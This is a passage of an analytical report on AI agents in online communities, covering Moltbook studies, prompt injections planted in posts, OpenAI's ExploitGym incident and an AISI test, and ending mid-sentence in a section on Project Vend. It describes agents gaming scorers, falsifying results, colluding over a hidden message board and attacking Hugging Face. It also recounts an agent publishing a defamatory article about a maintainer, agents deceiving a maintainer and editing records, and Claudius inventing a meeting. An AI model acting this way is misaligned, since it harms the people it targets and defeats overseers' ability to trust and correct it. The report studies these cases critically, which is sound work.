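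Luo and colleagues studied human influence by testing whether agents resemble their owners. They matched 10,659 agents with their owners' X accounts and compared each agent's posts with its owner's tweets on 43 features, including topics, moral language, mood and sentence length. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was also true of agents with no public profile text, which the researchers take as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. That is plausible, since an OpenClaw agent may have spent weeks working on its owner's email before it joined Moltbook. However, the resemblance could also come from a detailed SOUL.md, which outsiders can't see and which an agent can have even if its public profile is empty. Dictated posts would also resemble the person who dictated them, though the researchers report that possible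 puppet accounts did not change their related findings on privacy.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found an average overlap of only 1.9% between owners' and agents' vocabularies, but this is compatible with a strong resemblance. Their measure divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in the two combined. If an owner's X profile has 20 different words and the agent's posts have 1,000, the overlap can't exceed 2%, even if the agent uses every one of the owner's words.

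If Luo and colleagues are right, leaving an agent alone doesn't remove its owner's influence. An explicit persona seems to have a weaker influence. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that posts matched the agents' declared personas only weakly, and that the match weakened as the agents interacted more. Some later studies leave open how much of the activity was the agents' own. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that all its accounts were non-human, and *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) presents its results as patterns on Moltbook, not as clean evidence about independent agents.

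### Where the viral posts came from

Li traced six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li used a keyword search to find the earliest matching post or comment, then looked at the timing of its author's activity and at how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

| Theme | First match (UTC) | First author's timing | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
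| Consciousness | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January, 00:42 | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | 29 January, 20:40 | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not given | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
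| Secret languages | Not given | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the accounts that started themes had a usable timing score, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts were autonomous. Even if timing had nothing to do with who started a theme, there would be about a 51% chance that none of the four was autonomous.

The declines in share are weak evidence too, because every theme declined, including the one Li attributes to the site's own suggestions. Hostile content fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.14% in the 7 February draft, and to 0.06% when the data was extended to 10 February. If the cause had been operators losing access, the share should have recovered as they reconnected. The continued decline fits better with a passing fashion whose share of posts shrank further as tens of thousands of new accounts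 joined.

The search terms for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it too sophisticated for an "untrained system", but any current language model can write such a post, whether or not someone asks for it. The skill file invited agents to discuss their own lives, so they could have written most of the consciousness posts without people dictating them. The posts are not evidence of an inner life either. Vijoy Pandey of Cisco, quoted by BGR, thinks the agents were reproducing social media behaviour from their training.

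Hostility to humans peaked at about one post in 230. Some of it was spam. Li found 118 identical posts, all from very irregular accounts, that combined the slogan "No more humans" with a request for upvotes. The keyword search can't separate threats from jokes and role-play. At least one agent declined to join in, answering a post about nuclear war with 462 words on why it couldn't play the character.

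The clearest signs that people had a stake in what agents posted concern secret communication between agents, the theme for which Li's method gives the weakest result. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, looked up the owners of the agents behind some viral posts. He told Field that two prominent posts about secret messaging came from agents whose owners were marketing messaging apps for AI. The owners therefore had an obvious motive to write the posts themselves, though this doesn't prove that they did. This evidence also doesn't depend on any theory about posting intervals.

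PC Gamer's *Moltbook is like Reddit but only AI agents are allowed* includes two conflicting accounts of how the religion Crustafarianism began. The agent's owner wrote on X that he had given it access to Moltbook and gone to sleep, and that by morning it had designed a faith, built a website and gathered 43 prophets. A commentator said someone had directly told the model to try to create a religion. The agent could have written all the theology overnight in either case. The accounts differ on what it had been told to do before its owner went to bed, and only its chat log and SOUL.md could settle that.

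## What do agents pass on to one another when nobody moderates them?

An agent that read a post on Moltbook received it as text, just like its operator's rules and its own notes, no matter who was behind the post. The agent depended on its model to tell another agent's advice from an order.

Suppose one agent posts the tip "You'll work faster if you stop asking your human to confirm emails", and another agent fetches it at its next heartbeat. The second agent may ignore the tip, argue with it or follow it. If it also copies the tip into MEMORY.md, the tip will outlast the thread, and the agent may recommend it to others. Public data from Moltbook include agents' posts and replies, but not what the agents did afterwards.

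### Toxic posts and token promotion

For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 Moltbook posts from before 1 February. Two annotators labelled a random sample of 381 by topic and level of harm. The levels were safe, edgy, toxic (insults or hate speech), manipulative (such as appeals to fear or demands for obedience) and malicious (such as scams or attempts to obtain private data). The annotators agreed only moderately on the levels at first, so they revised the definitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the human labels with 91.86% accuracy and then labelled the remaining posts.

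It rated 18.6% of posts as toxic or worse, but more than half of these came from a single hour. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, agents published about 7,500 posts, of which the model rated 4,995 toxic or worse. Leaving out that hour changes the result considerably:

| Level | Share of all posts | Share outside the busiest hour |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or edgy | 81.4% | 91.2% |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 1.8% |
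| Manipulative | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Malicious | 1.4% | 1.6% |

One account may have caused most of the surge. An agent called Hackerclaw published 4,535 near-identical posts with the slogan "No more humans", seconds apart, although the site's rules allowed only one post every half hour. If those posts fell in the busiest hour, they would account for most of its harmful posts. Jiang and colleagues compare the surge to a crowd in which individuals lose their judgement, but a script that ignored the posting limit is a simpler explanation. Hackerclaw's posts can't explain the whole pattern, because busier hours tended to be more harmful throughout the period, with a correlation of 0.77. But traffic and outside attention both grew over those five days, so the crowding itself may not have made agents behave worse.

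Harm varied a lot by topic. Some 93% of posts about technology were safe, compared with 40% of posts about politics, of which there were only 624. Economic posts made up 9% of the total and about 40% of the malicious posts. The figures for malicious posts are the least certain, because a sample of 381 would contain only about five, too few to check how well the model recognised them.

Much of the economic content promoted cryptocurrency tokens, and four of the ten most upvoted posts named one in their titles. Another post advertised a religion called MEOWL and promised that "when Skynet rises, holders shall be spared". *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found one identical command for creating tokens 2,411 times under 136 agent names.

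Moltbook had some moderation, but it came late. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, collected posts on 9 February and again a week later. In between, the site deleted 57,093 posts, 86.8% of which matched the researchers' spam filter, mostly for token creation. The deletions included 89% of the posts made on 9 February. The true total is probably higher, because the first collection held only 93,171 posts and the researchers couldn't tell what the site had removed from the rest. Deleting a post also doesn't affect agents that have already read it and saved its contents. The clean-up didn't revive discussion either. Posts up to 6 February had 31.7 comments on average, while those from 10 February onwards had 1.7.

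### Planted instructions

Some posts tried to give agents orders. Jiang and colleagues quote one, disguised as a system alert, that told agents to publish their login keys in the thread within ten minutes or be permanently disconnected. Zhang and colleagues describe a post with a hidden line asking agents to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and their username. This was a harmless test of which agents obey text they come across, and counting the replies would measure obedience directly.

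Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from 28 January to 5 February for wording typical of attacks, and flagged 15,915 cases. They classed 61.5% as API injection, which targets the interfaces that programs use, 31.9% as social engineering, which relies on persuasion instead of a software fault, and 3.7% as prompt injection. They conclude that social engineering "far outperforms" prompt injection, but these percentages are shares of attempts and don't measure how often each kind succeeded.

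The paper also cites the popularity of attacks as evidence that they work. Posts flagged as attacks had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. But the four highest-scoring posts on the site, all classed as social engineering, had between 586,000 and 731,000 points each, in a dataset with only 27,269 agents. Three of them came from EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, whose comments Li had found arriving within seconds of each other on hundreds of posts. Another post described a fault in the voting system and included a script to exploit it. The votes were therefore probably manufactured. Those four posts received at least 56% of all points given to attack posts. Without them, the average for attack posts would be at most 136 and could be lower than the average for ordinary posts.

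The same study used pattern matching to find 25,376 possible leaks, including 572 strings that looked like login keys and 6,128 references to agents' instructions. This method can't distinguish working keys from invented examples, and one account produced over 8,000 of the matches.

### Whether other agents objected

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents for signs that agents correct one another. They counted a post as "action-inducing" if it contained even one cue from a list that included "run", "should", "must" and "how to", and 7,173 posts (18.4%) met this criterion. They also sorted comments by keyword, with "unsafe" or "risky" marking an objection and "good idea" an endorsement. Most comments fell into neither group. Endorsements outnumbered objections overall, but objections made up a larger share of replies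 to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts.

Manik and Wang interpret this as agents selectively regulating risky content, but the result may instead reflect how their word lists classify replies. If one agent writes "You should check every skill before you install it" and another replies "Agreed, unknown skills are risky", the method records an objection to a risky instruction, although the advice was sensible and the reply agreed with it. Such exchanges may have been common, because security warnings were popular on Moltbook. Chen and colleagues cite a warning about a credential stealer disguised as a weather skill, which an agent had reportedly found by scanning 286 skills. Manik and Wang's sample also contains only one comment for every seven posts, a far lower ratio than in other Moltbook datasets.

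Zhang and colleagues looked at replies to the posts they had flagged as attacks. They classed 7.5% as defensive, 4.9% as compliant, and 17% as philosophical discussion of the post. The "compliant" label describes only a reply's wording, so the 4.9% doesn't measure how many agents obeyed, because agents may have claimed to act without doing so or obeyed without replying.

### Agents with email and a shared chat

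In a laboratory, researchers can record what an agent does after it reads a message. Shapira and colleagues gave each of their six agents its own virtual computer with unrestricted command-line access and helped the agents set up email accounts. Four agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and shared a server on the chat service Discord, while two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. Some of the twenty researchers dealt with the agents honestly, and others tried to trick them.

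The paper presents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, believed someone who falsely claimed to be their owner, and got stuck in loops that used up resources. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it protected a secret by disabling its whole email client, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing a job when the state of the computer showed they hadn't. Such a report is worse on a shared channel, where another agent may rely on it.

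The agents also affected each other. Unsafe practices spread from one to another, and in one case agents passed on defamatory claims.

Five further cases describe attacks that failed. Agents recognised an instruction broadcast to them as a violation of policy, refused to help forge an email, declined to tamper with data files, and rejected an attempt at manipulation. In the fifth case, agents coordinated over suspicious requests to look at their configuration files, so the same kind of channel that spread unsafe practices could also help agents resist attacks. The researchers chose which cases to present, so the eleven cases in which agents failed and the five in which they resisted can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

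### A message board inside OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and many went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. Two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, wrote the main outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reconstructed the events from the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include the reasoning that the models wrote before acting, and any statement about what the agents believed is based on that reasoning.

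The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. On the evening of 8 July an agent with one of these impossible tasks set up the main board and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack, which gave them access to private data.

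On the first evening, the agents mostly asked questions and requested help. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning. Later they mostly swapped information and ideas, especially ways to cheat. Agents with identical tasks formed teams, and some warned newcomers away from information that they thought would get them disqualified. The agents developed labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting each other's work, but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

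Agents divided work mainly by sending one another assignments. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own results but give the rest useful information. "Please honor commit", one recruiter wrote. During the attack, new coordinators emerged and assigned agents to separate parts of it.

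Within hours the agents had worked out how to get the correct answer to any of their tasks. They didn't just submit it, because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so they could have received full marks. Most of what they did next was an attempt to get around the check they expected.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents broke in to steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

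Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help everyone cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They may also have treated assignments from other agents as legitimate instructions. One researcher noted that the agents' training had rewarded or taught collaboration in certain cases, which could explain this, but the investigators were not asked to look into it. A few agents held back. LessWrong readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed to one that called the activity malicious and stayed out. They also noted that the agent that found the stolen credentials later vetoed a plan to deceive people.

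At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain falsified results. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests. When the agents reasoned about altering records, they had the automated scorer in mind, not people. People weren't watching closely, though. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

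### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and nearly all their material is from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, and agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

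The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. The same model ran the remaining 5% or so of the agents on the board. The analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description.

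The totals are fairly reliable despite this. The investigators had a copy of the board's contents, and after tracing 100 random messages, they concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of its activity. The account of motives is less reliable because it depends much more on which passages the analysis agents selected and how they summarised them.

### How far the three settings support one another

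Li and colleagues found no sign that reading or commenting on a Moltbook post changed what an agent wrote next, whereas OpenAI's agents changed course within hours of reading the board. These findings are compatible because the two groups had very different reasons to pay attention. OpenAI's agents nearly all ran on one model and faced similar tasks and a common obstacle, so another agent's message could be directly useful. They also had large budgets, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. A Moltbook agent had little to gain from another agent's post. Instructions may spread best when they help the reader with something it is already trying to do, but the two settings differ in too many ways to establish this.

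In the laboratory study, unsafe practices also spread between agents built on other companies' models, which makes it harder to attribute the problem entirely to one unusual OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised boards among other companies' agents. Neither source gives a rate for ordinary use. Shapira and colleagues were trying to cause failures, and many agents in ExploitGym had tasks they could not complete honestly.

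The OpenAI transcripts also weaken the most reassuring result from Moltbook. Manik and Wang treat cautionary language as a sign that agents restrain each other. OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong, and most of them joined it anyway.

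## What have agents done in online communities built for people?

Agents have also joined communities whose rules were written for people, many of which rely on volunteers. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to an open-source program by opening a pull request, and a maintainer, often unpaid, decides whether to accept it. Maintainers have to read a proposal before turning it down, so an agent that submits proposals around the clock can take up much of a maintainer's free time even if none of its code is accepted.

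### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, opened a pull request that offered a small speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteer maintainers, closed it. His account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the closure as routine. Matplotlib was getting a surge of poor AI-generated contributions, and its policy required new code to involve a person who could show that they understood the change.

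The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing and benchmarking it than the change itself would have taken him. Projects leave such tasks open so newcomers can learn on something small, and the effort of preparing them is wasted on an agent that won't stay with the project.

The agent replied on GitHub with a link to a roughly 1,100-word article on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the article, the agent accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to his fear of being replaced, and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed "Fight back" among the lessons learned. The agent later apologised in the thread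 and in another post, but the article stayed up and it kept submitting code to other projects.

The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine running the code, so they wouldn't have merged it from anyone. As one of Shambaugh's readers objected, a human beginner would have wasted their time on it too.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked to its article rather than to his account or the full thread. This is plausible because the article makes a coherent complaint to anyone who doesn't know why the task was reserved. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that were not his. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the reporter responsible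 said he had been ill and had accidentally used a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog in place of direct quotes. Ars Technica withdrew the story and apologised. Shambaugh could complain to an editor about the false quotations, but he could not complain to the agent's operator about the falsehoods in its article because at that point he did not know who the operator was.

### Who decided to publish it

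404 Media concluded from what was then online that outsiders couldn't know whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting autonomously or a person pretending to be one. Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well behave this way on its own, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do so. He considered the incident much worse than one in December, when agents in the AI Village project sent prominent programmers unwanted thank-you emails.

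Using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the article eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence of autonomy. It is good evidence that software was doing the work, since nobody keeps up that schedule for so long, but like Li's timing method for Moltbook, it doesn't show whether an operator gave the order. An operator could order an article with one message, which wouldn't appear in a record of public activity.

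Six days after the article, the operator came forward anonymously. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the agent "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, open pull requests, and set its own reminders to check for replies. The operator had also told it to blog often about its work and its interactions on GitHub, so that the operator could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

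The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published, and claimed to have responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but a "not" is probably missing, since the lines on either side are denials. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator apologizing if the experiment harmed Shambaugh personally.

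The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It opens by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and includes the line "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." It tells the agent to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. It also has one rule to limit the agent's behavior, which is not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. It doesn't ask for malice or contain any of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added. The agent could edit the file and had spent some time on Moltbook early on, so it may have written some of them itself.

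Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of the evidence he gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article with no instruction or review | 75% | Research and writing too fast for a person; an apology and no further attacks; the operator's account |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward |
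| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot for it, and there was no agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this type; reports of people posing as agents on Moltbook |

These estimates come from the person attacked, who has studied the case more closely than anyone else, but some are better supported than others. The speed, the writing style and the 59 hours count against a person working by hand, but they fit an agent following orders as well as one acting on its own. To tell those two apart, he relies on the apology, the lack of further attacks, and the account of an operator who had good reason to play down their own part. His evidence for the third explanation, a person working by hand, includes Li's figure from Moltbook. He takes it as a count of people posing as bots, but it measures only uneven timing.

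Even if the operator never asked for the article, they had asked the agent to blog about its dealings on GitHub, told it to answer critics without checking first, and left it running for six days afterwards. That setup could produce an attack without anyone ordering one. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account then became inactive on GitHub. He has some clues to the operator's location but has chosen not to share them.

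### Wikipedia and MoltMatch

A month later, Wikipedia's editors dealt with an agent whose operator was known. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, ran an account called TomWikiAssist that began editing in the first week of March, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. It wrote about Constitutional AI, a method of training language models, among other subjects. When editors questioned it, it admitted to being an AI, and one of them then blocked it indefinitely.

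The agent seems to have lost its Wikipedia account for skipping a procedure, so the block is not evidence that its articles were bad. Gizmodo attributes the block to unapproved bot scripts, and the agent gave the same explanation on its blog on 12 March: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair." Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* instead says the agent was blocked for breaching Wikipedia's standards on verifiability and neutrality, but Gadget Review's *AI Agent Gets Banned From Wikipedia* calls the articles well sourced.

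404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a post in which the agent objected to being questioned about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. The agent also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Tom's Guide reports that a human operator directed these protests, while most of the coverage treats them as the agent's own. Jacobs's instructions to the agent would show which version is right. The volunteers discussed the account at length, though it had been editing for less than two weeks.

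Jack Luo's agent made him a dating profile, which he said he hadn't asked for. *Hot bots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Star, identifies the site as a version of MoltMatch run by the company Nectar AI, where agents look for partners for their owners. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was. It had brought him no matches.

June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, fared worse than Luo. The site's third "most wanted" profile, under the name June Wu, used her photographs. She told AFP that she had no agent, didn't use dating apps, and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures, because the site let agents do little except swipe, match, message and tip. If he is right, this was ordinary impersonation by a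 person, and the agent only ran the profile. Luo's case is better evidence of an agent stretching a loose instruction, though it did him little harm.

### Accounts that hid what they were

MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist were easy to recognise as agents, but nobody recognised the AI accounts in an earlier experiment on Reddit. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where people present an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posed as people, including a survivor of sexual assault and a trauma counsellor. The community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, but its moderators found out only when the researchers told them. The moderators informed the members in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

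The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. That claim never went through peer review. The researchers said they read every comment before posting it, so the systems were not unsupervised agents. This human review did not protect readers from deception, because the reviewers were the ones deceiving them.

In July 2026, agents tried to deceive people online without being asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and had deliberately given them live internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a real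 maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also tried to persuade other people to run harmful code. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs with other models. The 21% is not a good estimate of the chance that a new run would include such an action, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left for them in public.

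The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, much like the impossible tasks in OpenAI's July test. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not specifically told them to leave people alone, since it saw no need to with models trained to behave well. AISI writes that it also gave no specific instruction against using the open internet, but OpenAI, quoted in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, said that both of its model's actions involved access that the prompt had forbidden.

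It is also unclear whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people, such as the maintainer, who had not volunteered for a test. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told reporters that Mythos 5 had apparently known, but AISI calls its own evidence mixed.

### The case for letting agents contribute

MJ Rathbun wrote to Shambaugh, "Judge the code, not the coder", and the argument doesn't depend on the conduct of whoever makes it. If a change fixes a bug and passes the project's tests, the program's users benefit no matter what wrote it. Many projects have more known bugs than people willing to fix them. Shambaugh sees "quite a lot of potential" for agents to improve software, though he thinks they aren't there yet. He wrote his reply on GitHub mostly for future agents that might read the page.

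Maintainers accept a good deal of work from coding agents. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (2025) collected about 456,000 pull requests by five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot, and found that maintainers accepted these less often than people's. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found a small gap in 157 open-source projects, where maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of similar pull requests by people. More than half of the merged Claude Code pull requests needed no further changes.

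Neither result applies easily to an agent like MJ Rathbun. The developers in the second study chose the task and submitted the result under their own names, and presumably many threw away bad attempts before anyone else saw them, whereas an unsupervised agent sends its bad attempts to the maintainer. The figures are from 2025, so today's models may well write better code, but maintainers still have to check it. A volunteer who has to read forty pull requests to find thirty good ones may still prefer ten from people who will answer questions and might become maintainers themselves.

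The strongest case is therefore for agent-written code that a person has adopted. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* roughly allows this. Contributors may use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas for a solution if they fully understand the result and could have solved the problem without it. Requiring a person to adopt the code excludes some good code, since an agent may find a correct fix that nobody adopts.

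### How communities have responded

Matplotlib now prohibits agents from interacting with the project directly, whether by opening pull requests, reporting issues or commenting. Its form for new pull requests asks contributors whether they used AI and how. Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests on tasks for beginners, and they may ban people who harm the project through irresponsible use of AI. Shambaugh wrote in the thread that personal attacks like MJ Rathbun's would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how this first case developed.

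Wikipedia already required approval for bots, but an agent's operator could apply for it. According to Gadget Review, Wikipedia's editors have since voted 40 to 2 for a rule against content generated by language models. The new rule removes that option.

Other projects have made it harder to submit anything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty, which paid for reports of security faults, at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports they received in 2025 had described a real vulnerability, and many of the rest were AI-generated. In February, GitHub gave projects the option of accepting pull requests only from existing collaborators, or from nobody. Ending a bounty removes the financial incentive to send junk reports, but it would not have deterred MJ Rathbun, whose operator wasn't seeking a reward. Restricting pull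 requests to existing collaborators would have blocked MJ Rathbun, but it would also have blocked every human newcomer.

Readers commenting on one of Shambaugh's posts reported that people had tried to stop the agent by covering its GitHub pages with prompt injections and text meant to make Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. This didn't stop the agent, which was still submitting code at the time. Shambaugh had noticed that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the affair. He attributed this to their safety filters, but the planted text is at least as likely a cause.

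Evidence that any of these measures work is thin. The best comes from Moltbook, where the cap on new agents' first-day activity had a large and immediate effect. But such a cap limits only what software can count, and the remaining posts may be no better. The known cases are discouraging for disclosure rules. Editors caught TomWikiAssist quickly, and it admitted to being an agent when they asked. MJ Rathbun had a website that identified it as an agent. The Zurich accounts broke a disclosure rule for about four months without the moderators noticing. If only honest agents get blocked, a disclosure rule may mainly encourage operators not to disclose.

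Human review stopped the malicious code in AISI's test, and an attentive maintainer can see that a pull request is dangerous without knowing who wrote it. But this defence depends on volunteers whose time the agents are using up.

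## What happened when agents were given a business or an open-ended goal?

MJ Rathbun's operator gave it one kind of work. In other public trials, organisers gave agents a whole role, such as shopkeeper or chief executive, and left most of the decisions to them. This is a harder test than a single task because an agent that wastes money one week has less to spend the next.

### Project Vend's first shop

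In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

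Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers on the chat service Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius wasn't told that they also played the wholesaler, or that its email tool couldn't send real emails. The trial therefore tested its decisions but not its dealings with real suppliers.

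Claudius lost money, although it quickly found suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for dangerous ones. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could get it free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's largest loss came from buying many of them and selling them for less than it had paid.

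Claudius didn't reliably learn from these mistakes either. An employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that it couldn't, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then claimed that someone had modified it to think it was human as an April Fool's joke, and wrote in its notes that it had learned this at a meeting with the security team, which never happened. After that it went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

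### From a $1 credit to a $49,000 debt

Andon Labs went on to put machines in other companies' offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six language models, more than 500 customers and over $14,000 in sales. No agent had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in. In one case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 talked itself into an enormous debt:

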